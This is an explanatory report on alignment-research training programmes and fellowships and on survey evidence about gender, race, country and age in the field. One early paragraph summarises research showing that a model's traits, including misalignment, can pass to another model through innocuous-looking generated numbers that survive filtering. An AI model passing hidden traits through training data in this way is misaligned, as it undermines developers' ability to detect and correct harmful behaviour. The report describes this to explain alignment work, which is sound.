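# Mentorship programmes for under-represented groups in AI alignment research, and the evidence on who works in the field

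## How do people become alignment researchers?

Technical alignment research uses experiments, engineering or mathematics to work out how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The field is young and grew out of a few small, mostly male communities. Several programmes now offer mentoring, training and retreats to women, Black researchers and people who live far from the field's main centres in London and Berkeley, California. What these programmes can change depends on how people enter the field and at what stage most people drop out.

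AI policy work, which concerns the laws and institutions that govern AI, is a separate occupation from alignment research, but the two share training programmes and some employers, and headcounts often combine them. Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, says two to three thousand people work full time on trying to make AI go well, a description that could include both groups.

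An example of the technical work is a project that Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues carried out in Anthropic's fellowship for newcomers. They had a language model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on them. The second model came to prefer owls too, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. Anthropic calls this subliminal learning. The effect persists when researchers filter the data rigorously, and it appears only when both models start from the same base model. Misalignment can spread in the same way. This matters for alignment because developers often train one model on text that another has written, and a bad trait could pass through text that looks harmless to any reader.

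A project like this needs little equipment by industry standards. Anthropic's fellows work mostly with open-source models and public interfaces. But the project needs someone who can judge which question is worth four months of work, and that skill is hard to learn from reading.

### From a first course to a first job

The usual first step is an introductory course. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is free, online and 30 hours long, spread over either six days or six weeks. For each session participants spend two to three hours reading and writing, then two hours on a video call with about eight others and a facilitator. The syllabus covers the main lines of research:

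- training models on human feedback;
- mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what the numbers inside a model compute;
- evaluations, which are tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour;
- AI control, or ways of using a model safely even if it turns out to be untrustworthy;
- scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system on tasks too hard for people to check directly.

BlueDot Impact has trained more than 10,000 people across all its courses since 2022, and by its own count, hundreds of them now work on AI safety in some form. Most people who take a course therefore do not end up in the field, which is roughly what one would expect, since a course is free and can be finished in a week.

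Many people turn to ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, to learn how to run experiments, which thirty hours of discussion will not teach. ARENA is a widely used practical curriculum in machine-learning engineering, and its staff also teach it in person at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared workspace. The eighth run took five weeks in May and June 2026, starting with an optional week on the basics of neural networks. Participants then spent one week each on transformers (the design behind current language models) and how to look inside them, on reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), on building evaluations, and finally on a project of their own.

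ARENA had 571 applications for that run, and 27 people started, just under 5%. The 26 who finished estimated, on average, that learning the material alone would have taken them between nine and ten weeks. One told the organisers that the speed mattered less than having a structure that made the learning happen at all. Six of the 26 had a full-time safety job lined up at the end, but all six had secured their offers before the course began, so the offers did not result from the course. Another six were in a hiring process, and eight more were applying for jobs. Eight participants had come to ARENA from safety work or another fellowship, so people do not always take these steps in the usual order.

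The next step after technical training is a mentored fellowship, in which a newcomer (a fellow) does research under an experienced mentor for weeks or months. ARENA lists several of these fellowships among its alumni's destinations, and BlueDot Impact presents its course as preparation for them. The best-known is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, originally ML Alignment and Theory Scholars).

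Fellows' paths vary more after the fellowship. Many take jobs at companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, at government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, or at non-profits such as Redwood Research. Others continue their own research on grants, and a smaller group start organisations. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that around 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded a safety start-up. Its examples include Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Timaeus, a research group. These founders go on to hire, so a fellowship's choice of fellows can affect who works in the field for some years afterwards.

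### Why mentors' time is scarce

Introductory courses are easy to expand. BlueDot Impact, for example, can take eight more people by adding one facilitator. Fellowships are harder to expand because each fellow needs regular time with someone who has done alignment research and can judge whether an idea is good. Most such people already have full-time research jobs, so the time they spend with a fellow is likely to come out of their own work.

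MATS tells fellows to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor. At the Alignment Research Center, a small group in Berkeley that works on mathematical explanations of neural networks, two or three hours a week is not uncommon. If every fellow in the summer 2026 cohort met alone with a mentor for the minimum hour, mentors would spend 120 hours a week in these meetings, not counting time spent reading drafts or interviewing applicants. Some mentors save time by meeting their fellows as a group. MATS also employs research managers, who meet most fellows weekly, coordinate projects and help fellows when their research gets stuck.

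Mentorship places seem to be limited by the time of researchers whose judgement a fellowship trusts and by the money to place newcomers with them, rather than by willingness to mentor. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, 115 prospective mentors applied for that cohort and 57 took part. Some of the others presumably lacked the research record that MATS wanted, and each additional mentor also means more fellows to pay and house.

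Because of this scarcity, selection for fellowships helps determine who enters the field. Fellows finish with a completed piece of research and a senior colleague who can vouch for it, and an employer who has never met them can judge both. The largest group of MATS mentors shares one application and jointly supervises many projects. Fellows in this group who get further funding and mentoring after the programme usually become first or joint first author of a paper. Applicants who are not accepted must produce such evidence another way. Because mentors rank the people who apply to work with them, researchers already in the field have a large say in who joins it.

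People can also enter the field without being accepted to a mentorship programme such as MATS. A doctoral student can do alignment research with a university supervisor, and BlueDot Impact reports that many of its alumni moved into safety roles straight from industry. Rejected applicants can also reapply, and MATS routinely accepts people who have applied several times before.

### MATS in 2026

The summer 2026 MATS cohort (10.0) was the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The number of fellows rose from 98 a year earlier, while the number of mentors grew much faster. MATS also added its first autumn cohort in 2026, as part of a move to three cohorts a year.

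The main programme is full-time and lasts 10 to 12 weeks, normally in person in Berkeley or London. Fellows spend the early weeks choosing a project with their mentor and, according to *Applying to MATS*, learning what good progress looks like when nobody has set the problem in advance. They traditionally submit a research plan about halfway through and present their results at a symposium at the end. Fellows working with the large joint group of mentors start faster. Dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects in a single session, fellows get about a week to try some out, and each has an assignment from the second week.

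MATS fellows in the summer 2026 cohort received $15,000 for twelve weeks. For the twelve weeks from January 2027, MATS has raised this to $6,400 a month, or $19,200 in total, and also covers housing, meals and travel. Fellows who do well can apply to stay for another 6 to 12 months, now at $7,680 a month, and roughly 80% of those who apply get the extension. For many, the extension is probably the more important part of the programme, since twelve weeks is a short time to start, finish and publish anything.

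MATS counts 631 alumni and reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security. It selects applicants for their promise and interest in the subject, so many of them would probably work in the field even if the programme had taught them little. The 75% figure also covers more than technical alignment, since MATS has seven tracks, including policy and governance, biosecurity, and a new one for people who want to found organisations.

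### The laboratories' own fellowships

Two of the companies that build the most capable models now run their own fellowships. Anthropic's lasts four months, and more than 200 people have been through it since early 2025. Anthropic's researchers pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor who proposed it. Over 65% of fellows have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of those in past cohorts have joined Anthropic full-time.

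In its advertisement for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic gave higher figures, stating that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers and over 40% had received a full-time offer. The difference is weak evidence of a decline, because some papers are not yet published, some people turn down offers, and the newer figures include fellows who have had less time to publish. On either set of figures, the fellowship also serves as a long job interview, and the same advertisement asks for applicants interested in a permanent role at the company.

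Anthropic paid its 2026 fellows $3,850 a week. Two weeks' pay was more than fellows at MATS received in a month, although MATS also provided free housing. Anthropic also provides about $15,000 a month for computing. It does not require a doctorate or published papers, and OpenAI requires no particular qualification and gives priority to research ability. Anthropic's fellows must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, because it does not sponsor visas. MATS arranges visas for fellows who come to Berkeley.

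OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in April 2026 with a pilot Safety Fellowship (OpenAI, 2026). It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, so it has no results yet. Fellows work with OpenAI mentors and must produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. They do not get access to the company's internal systems. Fellows receive $3,850 a week, the same as Anthropic's 2026 rate, and up to $15,000 a month for computing, according to Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026). OpenAI has not announced how many fellows it will take.

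The two programmes offer similar pay, and both work with Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. Constellation provides workspace for both groups of fellows, manages Anthropic's applications and interviews, and replies to OpenAI's applicants.

### Two communities around the field

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to find the most effective ways to do good with their money and careers. It was an early source of the field's recruits and funding.

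The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, an internet forum whose members discuss how to reason well and make better decisions. Much of the early discussion of alignment took place there, and the rationalist and alignment communities have always shared members.

Both still account for a good deal of the field's recruitment. MATS posts its calls for applications on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. For its eighth run, ARENA advertised in what its staff call "relatively narrow channels", including the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism. The staff chose these channels to reach people who already knew something about AI safety. This saves them from sifting through applications from people with no interest in the subject, but presumably also means that some capable people never hear of the course.

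### How to read the gender figures

Some sources on the field describe gender as a ratio of men to women, others as a count or a percentage. Women's share, which is the number of women divided by the total number of women and men, puts these figures on one scale. Non-binary people are reported separately. If there are *r* men for every woman, women's share is 1/(1 + *r*), so a ratio of four men to one woman is a share of 1/5, or 20%.

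In ARENA's eighth cohort, for example, seven of the 26 people who finished were women (27%). If the other 19 were all men, that is about 2.7 men to each woman. The cohort before it had ten women among 29 participants (34%). Each person in a group of 26 accounts for almost four percentage points, so the gap would have closed if two more of the 26 had been women.

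## Who works in the field, and is that changing?

About one in ten of the alignment researchers who answered a survey in spring 2024 were women. Women made up 32% of applicants to MATS for summer 2026, and their share has risen in each of the last three cohorts. The difference between these figures does not measure how much the field has changed, because the survey covered people already working in it, while MATS applicants are hoping to join. There is much less evidence on race, country and age.

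### The 2024 survey

In spring 2024, AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, surveyed about 125 technical alignment researchers and about 250 people in effective altruism who did not work on alignment. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the results for the alignment researchers. AE Studio recruited nearly all respondents in both groups through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and offered to donate $40 for each eligible person who filled in the form, which took about 15 minutes.

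Women made up just over 10% of the alignment researchers, or about 13 people, compared with about 33% of the effective altruism group.

For a random sample of 125, a result of 10% would be compatible with a true share of about 6% to 17%. This sample was not random, but it was large relative to the field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that technical AI safety had the equivalent of about 300 full-time researchers in 2022 and 600 in 2025, so the survey may have reached between a fifth and two fifths of the field. That count comes from a list of known organisations and probably misses some people.

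One reader of the results, who had started the survey but not finished it, doubted that the respondents were the people most would picture on hearing "alignment researcher". The reader, who called this speculation, expected busy, senior people to ignore a survey from a little-known company, leaving a more junior group, often without full-time posts. On this view, the 18% who described themselves as leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation mostly run small, informal ones.

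The survey team replied that their respondents included people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Redwood Research. About 80% had funding for their work at the time, and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. The team also pointed out that $40 for 15 minutes is equivalent to $160 an hour.

The reply is convincing about whether most respondents did alignment research, but less so about their seniority. A single respondent was enough to put an employer on the list, and the list also includes training programmes such as AI Safety Camp. If senior people were missing from the survey, the true share of women was probably below 10%, because MATS's mentors, the most senior group with a known gender ratio, were even more male.

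The bias could also run the other way, because researchers who never read the two forums were unlikely to hear of the survey. The effective altruism group allows a rough check, because a much larger survey of that movement in 2024 had 504 women and 1,318 men among its respondents. Women were 28% of that total, compared with 33% in AE Studio's survey, so AE Studio's way of recruiting does not seem to have put women off in general.

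MATS asked the authors whether the more experienced respondents were more often men. They answered that the ratio of men to women looked more like 5 to 1 when they split the sample at six months of experience, 8 to 1 at one year, and 9 to 1 otherwise. They seem to mean that the newest researchers included the largest share of women, around 17%. Only about 30 respondents had a year's experience or less, so this is based on a handful of women.

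Nobody appears to have repeated the survey, so its figures are best read as a record of the field in early 2024, two and a half years ago.

### MATS's ratios from 2024

MATS responded to the survey by publishing some ratios of its own.

| Group | Men per woman | Women's share |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants, winter 2023–24 | 4.6 | 17.9% |
| Fellows, winter 2023–24 | 4 | 20.0% |
| Mentors, winter 2023–24 | 12 | 7.7% |
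| Applicants, summer 2024 | 2.6 | 27.8% |

MATS interpreted the jump in applicants between the two cohorts as a sign of a large recent change in who was entering the field. That may be right, but two cohorts are weak evidence of a trend, and MATS did not report how many applicants had given their gender.

The winter cohort was small, with 63 fellows and 20 mentors according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. The ratio of 4 men to 1 woman among fellows therefore means about 13 women. The 12 to 1 ratio among mentors doesn't match any split of 20, since one woman would make it 19 to 1 and two would make it 9 to 1. MATS probably left out a few mentors whose gender it did not know, and the ratio is most likely based on one or two women.

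The current ratio among mentors would be useful to know because they choose the fellows, but MATS does not seem to have published it. *MATS Mentor Selection* has a section on "mentor demographics" for winter 2024–25, but it sorts the mentors by research area. The programme has since grown to 100 mentors, so the old ratio is a poor guide to the current one.

### Applicants from 2024 to 2026

The best evidence on who is trying to enter the field comes from MATS's admissions records. MATS (2026) posted an analysis of five cohorts in May 2026, mainly to help design its autumn selection process. The counts in the table below come from MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, which covers the four most recent cohorts. "Passed" means mentors judged the applicant good enough for the programme.

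| Cohort | Women applying | Men applying | Women's share | Women who passed | Men who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 (winter 2024–25) | 126 | 377 | 25.0% | 14 (11.1%) | 31 (8.2%) |
| 8.0 (summer 2025) | 228 | 597 | 27.6% | 12 (5.3%) | 42 (7.0%) |
| 9.0 (winter 2025–26) | 205 | 484 | 29.8% | 21 (10.2%) | 45 (9.3%) |
| 10.0 (summer 2026) | 430 | 918 | 31.9% | 30 (7.0%) | 76 (8.3%) |
| All four | 989 | 2,376 | 29.4% | 77 (7.8%) | 194 (8.2%) |

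Women's share of applicants rose by 6.9 percentage points over the four cohorts (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 11 points), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase. The cohorts had 14, 20, 11 and 25 non-binary applicants, and seven of these 70 passed. The combined share of women and non-binary applicants grew, as MATS says, but the non-binary share alone fell from 2.7% to 1.8% of applicants with a known gender.

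The main weakness of these figures is that they omit many applicants. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives 878, 1,454, 1,296 and 2,210 completed applications, so the gender table covers only 54% to 62% of each cohort. The rise could partly reflect a change in who answers the question. In cohort 7.0, 361 applicants have no recorded gender. If about 41% of them were women, and non-respondents in cohort 10.0 resembled respondents, women's share would have been the same in both cohorts. For that to be true, women must have been much more likely than men to skip the question in 7.0, which seems unlikely but possible.

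The records also cover all of MATS's tracks, including policy. Among 719 applicants to the summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 cohorts, interest in AI governance leaned most towards women, and interest in mechanistic interpretability leaned most towards men. Women's share of applicants for technical alignment research is therefore probably somewhat lower than the table's figures.

The rise among applicants has not yet produced a clear rise among the people selected. Women made up 31% of those who passed in cohort 7.0, then 22%, 32% and 28% in the next three cohorts. Only 12 to 30 women passed each time, so these percentages would fluctuate even if nothing had changed. All four are above the 20% that MATS reported for fellows in winter 2023–24, although passing is not quite the same as taking up a place.

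### The missing figures for summer 2024

The 2026 analysis leaves out cohort 6.0, which ran in summer 2024. MATS's stated reason is that this cohort "didn't collect demographics", but in 2024 MATS published a ratio of 2.6 men to 1 woman for applicants to the same cohort.

MATS probably did have gender data for some applicants to the summer 2024 cohort (6.0), perhaps from a separate or optional form, but these answers never reached the files used for the later analysis. The 719 applicants mentioned above had all given their gender, and they came from cohorts 6.0 and 7.0 combined. The 2026 table has 517 applicants with a known gender in cohort 7.0, including non-binary applicants. If those 517 were among the 719, then about 202 had applied to cohort 6.0.

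This is a guess based on two totals, which MATS may have prepared in different ways. If it is right, the 2.6 to 1 ratio covers about 17% of the 1,184 people who completed an application that summer, and is too weak to use as the start of a trend. The increase from 25.0% to 31.9% is more reliable because all four figures come from one analysis.

### Do women and men have the same chance of getting in?

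Over the four cohorts, 77 of 989 women passed (7.8%), as did 194 of 2,376 men (8.2%). At the men's rate, 81 women would have passed, four more over two years. Women passed at a higher rate than men in cohorts 7.0 and 9.0 and at a lower rate in 8.0 and 10.0. There is no sign of a large gap in either direction, even though MATS changed its review process for 10.0.

Allowing for chance, the figures are consistent with women passing anywhere from about a quarter less often than men to about a quarter more often, so a moderate gap is still possible.

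Similar pass rates would not prove that selection is fair, even if the numbers were much larger, because the women and men who apply may differ in strength. Female applicants might be stronger, for example, if women tend to apply only when they are confident of their chances. Suppose that 12% of the women who apply could do the work well, but only 8% of the men. A process that passed 8% of each group would turn away at least a third of the capable women. If female applicants were weaker on average, equal rates would instead mean that mentors were favouring them.

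A better test would look at how people perform after admission. If women had to meet a higher standard to get in, those admitted should on average do better than the men. MATS asks mentors to evaluate their fellows, and its *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* analyses what predicts these evaluations for 150 fellows from cohorts 7.0 to 9.0. If women's share of these fellows matched their share of the people who passed, about 42 would be women, which is enough to detect only a large difference. Mentors' ratings could also share any bias in their choice of fellows.

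Applicants' strength is also hard to adjust for in advance. In the same analysis, the content of people's applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later evaluations, depending on the cohort. Two groups with equally strong applications could still differ in how well they would do.

MATS removed duplicate entries within each cohort but not across cohorts, so the 989 in the pooled figures are applications rather than 989 different women. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* shows that about 26% of applicants to cohort 10.0 had applied before. Of these returning applicants, 15.2% received a ranking from at least one group of mentors, compared with 6.2% of first-timers.

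A person's chance of eventually getting in is therefore higher than the 8% pass rate. A woman who fails twice and then passes adds three applications and one pass to the table. If men and women reapply at different rates after a rejection, the pooled rates would misrepresent how their chances compare. MATS could check this, since its records use the same identifier for each person across cohorts.

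For cohorts 7.0 and 8.0, the analysis also uses a proxy for passing instead of the mentors' judgement. This is less of a problem for comparing women with men than for comparing cohorts, as long as the proxy works equally well for women and men. The analysis site does not name an author, and its written summaries are less reliable than its tables, which they sometimes contradict. MATS states, for instance, that the share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree has grown, but the table on the same page shows it falling from 44% in cohort 6.0 to 35% in cohort 10.0.

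### Comparison with AI research as a whole

Women are a minority throughout AI research. The best current source is Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual compilation of data on AI. It uses records from the company Zeki, which identifies leading AI authors and inventors from their papers, datasets and models.

In 2025 women made up 27.7% of this group in the United States and 27.4% in Britain, the two countries where MATS runs its programme. Across the 21 countries in the data, women's share ranged from 17.5% in Japan to 32.3% in Saudi Arabia. The share has been flat in almost every country since 2010. The data do not cover China.

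Hiring figures are similar. Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) reports, using LinkedIn data, that women made up 26% of new hires into AI roles in the United States in 2025, compared with half of new hires in other occupations. Women's share is lower, at 18%, for "member of technical staff", the job title that AI laboratories often give their researchers and engineers (Fortune, 2026, also using LinkedIn data).

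Women made up 28% of the people who passed at MATS over the four cohorts, which is close to these figures for AI in general. Their share of ARENA's last two cohorts, 34% and 27%, is in the same range. It was far lower among alignment researchers in 2024 (10%) and MATS's mentors that winter (8%). So the share of women among newcomers to alignment is now roughly the same as in the rest of AI research, while the people already established in the field were, at least in 2024, much more often men. The comparison is loose, because fellowship applicants are usually at an earlier stage than those Zeki would count as leading authors.

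If newcomers continue to be more mixed than the people already in the field, the field as a whole should follow, but with a delay. Suppose that the 300 people doing technical work in 2022 were 10% women and all stayed, and that the 300 who had joined by 2025 were 28% women. Women would then make up 19% of the field (114 of 600), so the field would have doubled in size and still have a much lower share of women than its newest cohort. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the present share, people do leave, and many enter without going through MATS.

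### Race, country and age

There is no good figure for the racial make-up of the field. MATS compared pass rates for the six largest racial groups among its applicants but found the results hard to interpret, because most groups were small and many applicants to cohort 9.0 had not answered the question about race. There seem to be no published figures for people already working as alignment researchers.

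The nearest substitute is the larger 2024 survey of effective altruism, in which 75% of respondents described themselves as white, down from 88.5% in 2017. These figures are an unreliable guide to alignment. The two communities overlap, but their proportions of women were very different in the same year, and they could differ just as much on race. Programmes for Black researchers therefore have no field-wide baseline for judging their effect.

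AE Studio asked its respondents something about where they lived but left this out of its main write-up, and there does not appear to be any other count of alignment researchers by country. Figures for AI as a whole show how concentrated research is. Stanford HAI counts about 220,500 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States, 50,500 in India, 48,500 in Germany and 34,400 in Britain. Sub-Saharan Africa produced 0.8% of AI publications in 2024, and Latin America and the Caribbean 1.2%. The authors' location is unknown for 37% of publications, so the true shares are probably a little higher. Alignment research may well be more concentrated, given how much of the training for it takes place in Berkeley and London.

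The AE Studio survey is again the only source on age. Most of the alignment researchers it surveyed were under 30, whereas most of the effective altruism group were over 30. Only about 40% of the alignment researchers had been involved for two years or more, so many were probably at the start of their careers.

MATS doesn't publish applicants' ages, but it does give some information about their education. In cohort 9.0, 35% were at bachelor's level, 36% at master's level and 28% at doctoral level. In cohort 10.0, the doctoral share fell to 8%, but the percentages add up to only 75%, compared with about 100% for earlier cohorts, so a quarter of applicants are unaccounted for. A change in the application form is a more likely explanation for the drop than a collapse in interest among people with doctorates.

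## Why has the group that founded and leads the field been so narrow?

Many of the field's early researchers and donors were readers of LessWrong, where about nine in ten people who answered a 2011 survey were men. That history doesn't explain why the readership was so male or why the imbalance lasted as the field grew. People in the field usually cite the subjects that researchers studied, recruitment through personal networks, differences in research interests, culture and conduct, or the difficulty of moving to a few expensive cities. The subjects people studied probably account for the largest part of the gender gap.

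### Where the first organisations came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. It later moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and was among the first groups to work on alignment full-time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and effective altruism took shape in the same city a few years later. Yudkowsky started the forum LessWrong in 2009, and it supplied people and money to both existing and later organisations.

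*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces the field to effective altruism and the study of existential risks, threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The field's ideas spread through web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. According to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, members of this community have since moved into technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

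Most of these routes bypassed universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers worried about existential risk as having built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. People without the usual qualifications could contribute, but only if they came across the right websites or knew someone who read them.

Some founders had more conventional backgrounds. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, started a centre for alignment research at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. OpenAI and DeepMind also hired machine-learning researchers with no particular ties to either community.

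### What the early surveys found

In 2011, 1,090 people answered a survey of LessWrong readers. There were 92 women and 972 men, so women's share was 8.6%, about three times the proportion in 2009. 944 respondents described themselves as white and four as black. Half were 25 or younger. About a third were computer scientists, while only 63 worked in or studied the social sciences.

Respondents had mostly found the site by reading. Of them, 259 came through blogs, 196 through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, 121 through friends and only one through a class. Many were already worried about AI. Unfriendly AI was the second most common choice for the risk to humanity they feared most, with 180 responses, behind an engineered pandemic.

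The best early source on the other community is *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, which covers 813 people who considered themselves members of the movement. More of them first heard of it through LessWrong than through any other source. The Bay Area was the most common place to live, followed by London and Oxford. MIRI ranked fourth among the charities they gave to, behind three that work on global poverty and health. Later tables for the same survey show 194 women (22.9%) and 655 men.

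A reader with training in statistics argued that these figures were almost uninterpretable because the survey had been promoted unevenly. LessWrong had advertised it on its main page, but Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge part of their income to charity, had not emailed its members about it. The critic thought the survey might have over-sampled LessWrong readers by only 5–10%, but would not have been very surprised if it had over-sampled them by a factor of three.

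This matters most for estimating LessWrong's role in recruitment. About 39% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism there. If they were three times as likely as others to answer the survey, the true figure would be about 18%, which is still a lot for one website. Over-sampling a very male forum would also make the movement look more male than it was. By 2024, LessWrong's share had fallen below 10%.

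In the 2024 survey of the effective altruism community, almost 30% of respondents who named a university had attended one ranked in the world's top 25. Oxford, Cambridge and Harvard were named most often.

This evidence bears only indirectly on the founder pool, meaning the people who started the field's organisations and those well placed to start the next ones. Nobody appears to have published a count of founders by gender, race or nationality. AE Studio's 2024 survey included people who led alignment organisations, but its published results do not give their gender separately. The nearest figure is MATS's ratio of 12 men to 1 woman among its mentors in winter 2023–24, but many mentors have not founded an organisation.

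### The subjects people studied

Alignment recruits heavily from software engineering, physics and mathematics. MATS has cited rough figures that put men at about 80% of people in software engineering and physics, and about 60% in mathematics. A field that drew from these subjects without favouring either sex would therefore be between 20% and 40% women, depending on the mix, and about 27% women if it drew equally from all three.

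That is very close to the share of women among applicants who passed MATS's selection in its last four cohorts (28%), and far above their share among working alignment researchers in 2024 (about 10%). Recruitment from software engineering and physics alone could account for four men to each woman, but the survey found about nine.

The explanation could still hold if the founders came from especially male parts of these subjects, such as competitive programming or mathematical logic. This is plausible for an organisation like MIRI, which concentrated on mathematical theory, but nobody has published data on founders' degrees that would test it. These subjects also do little to explain the field's narrowness in race or nationality, because computer science and engineering draw large numbers of students in many countries that have hardly any alignment researchers.

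### Personal networks

People tend to know others like themselves, so a field that recruits through friends should keep drawing in the same kinds of people. MATS has relied partly on such ties. *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24* invited readers to recommend people who might be a good fit, and *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* describes advertising to student groups already working on AI safety.

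The best evidence on recruitment comes from effective altruism, and it does not fit this account well. Respondents to the movement's 2024 survey said where they first heard of it. The last column below is an estimate, calculated by applying the percentages in the table to the numbers of women and men who took part.

| First heard of effective altruism through | Women | Men | Women's share (estimate) |
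|---|---|---|---|
| A personal contact | 25.5% | 15.2% | 39% |
| A local or university group | 11.4% | 7.2% | 38% |
| 80,000 Hours | 19.5% | 14.3% | 34% |
| LessWrong | 3.6% | 7.7% | 15% |
| Astral Codex Ten | 3.4% | 9.9% | 12% |

Women were more likely than men to have come in through someone they knew, and to call personal contact important to their getting involved (52% against 43%). The routes with the highest proportion of men were LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with rationalists, both of which anyone can read online.

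The recruitment channels with the fewest women seem to be particular websites, and personal contact may be one of the better ways to bring women in. This counts somewhat against the view that informal recruitment keeps women out. But the survey only reached people who had joined, so it cannot show how many women were never invited. Women may also need more personal encouragement to join a mostly male group, in which case their reliance on contacts would be a result of the imbalance.

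Among respondents who were not white, 22.4% had first heard of the movement through 80,000 Hours, compared with 13.4% of white respondents. White respondents were more likely to have first heard of it through a podcast. An organisation that gives careers advice to anyone who asks may reach a wider range of people than programmes whose audience already follows the same people.

Networks probably matter more for getting a job or starting an organisation than for hearing about the field. A founder needs early staff, a co-founder and a donor willing to trust an unproven team, and all of these are easier to find among friends. There are no published figures on how alignment founders met their early staff, co-founders and donors.

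### Research interests

MATS compared the interests of 719 applicants by gender. Interest in mechanistic interpretability skewed most towards men, and interest in AI governance skewed most towards women. Interest in cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems and people can work together for mutual benefit, also skewed towards women.

In AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers, women were similarly less in favour of "controlling" AI systems than men were, and more in favour of "coexistence". The sample included about 13 women, so a few different answers could have changed that result.

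Differences in interests could help explain why technical alignment has fewer women than AI policy. They are less useful for explaining the shortage of women in the field as a whole, because MATS's comparison covers only applicants. It leaves out women who had never heard of interpretability, or who had looked at the field and decided against it.

The pattern may also have the same cause as the first explanation. MATS suggested that interpretability attracts men because software engineering, physics and mathematics do, and that governance attracts women because the humanities do. If so, treating subjects and interests as separate causes would count much of the same effect twice. Interests also depend on what work is available. If the early organisations had hired more social scientists, for instance, alignment research might cover different topics and interest different people.

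### Culture and conduct

Claire Short founded Athena, a mentorship programme for women in alignment research. In *Announcing Athena* (Short, 2023), she wrote that alignment has "a very specific culture" that can seem unwelcoming to people it has not traditionally included. The hurdles she listed included bias, family obligations, romantic approaches from male colleagues, isolation and a lack of role models. She gave these as reasons for starting the programme and did not offer data on how common each one is.

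Press reports that year described much more serious conduct. In February 2023 Time magazine published accounts from seven women who said they had experienced misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault in effective altruism. A month later Bloomberg published accounts from the Bay Area's rationalist community. Some of the women blamed the overlap between work and private life in these circles, where a man who made an advance might also influence a woman's next job or grant.

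A board member of Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, resigned over his past conduct, and the charity hired an outside law firm to investigate. The Centre already had a community health team, which handles complaints and can bar people from its events. Critics doubted that this team could be independent of the people it might have to investigate.

These accounts are good evidence that some women had bad experiences, and one well-known case can put off many people who were never involved. The accounts cannot show whether harassment was more common in alignment than in other male-dominated professions. Culture could explain why alignment had fewer women than AI research in general only if alignment's culture was worse.

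*Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about the wider profession. Its survey of people who work in AI and machine learning ran from November 2023 to March 2024 and had 1,260 participants, 796 of whom gave complete responses. The questions covered belonging, pay, misconduct and microaggressions, which are small everyday slights against members of marginalised groups.

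Of the 796 respondents, 384 reported experiencing microaggressions at work because they belonged to an under-represented group. The paper's counts imply a rate of about 56% among respondents who did not identify as men and 30% among men. Part of this gap comes from the wording, since many men do not belong to an under-represented group and so were unlikely to agree with the statement.

About 19% of survey respondents had thought about leaving their employer over diversity and inclusion at least several times a year. The rate was again higher among those who did not identify as men (roughly 21% against 15%), but by the paper's test, a pattern at least this strong would appear about 6% of the time if gender made no difference. Disabled respondents reported clearly worse experiences than others. Even so, the typical answer to most satisfaction questions was favourable.

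Abdulsalam and colleagues recruited largely through groups such as Women in Machine Learning and Black in AI. About 61% of their respondents were women, compared with the 22% they cite for the AI workforce. People with something to report were probably more likely to answer, while anyone who had left AI altogether was unlikely to see the survey. The paper does not report results for alignment researchers separately. The 67 respondents from Google DeepMind, which employs some alignment researchers, gave slightly better ratings than people elsewhere, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

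In surveys of effective altruism, women make up a larger share of people who joined recently than of those who joined early, and AE Studio's survey found the same pattern in alignment. We would expect this if the culture drives women out, but also if recruitment had improved and nobody had left. Telling these explanations apart would require following the same people for several years, which nobody appears to have done in alignment.

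### Money, visas and location

Moving to the Bay Area or London for an uncertain career is easier for people with savings, a passport that lets them travel, and no dependants.

Visas have been an obstacle even for people a programme has already accepted. *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24* warned that some applicants would need a visitor visa, which could take much longer to obtain than the online authorisation available to citizens of certain countries. *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow* lists London as a fallback for people who cannot enter the United States.

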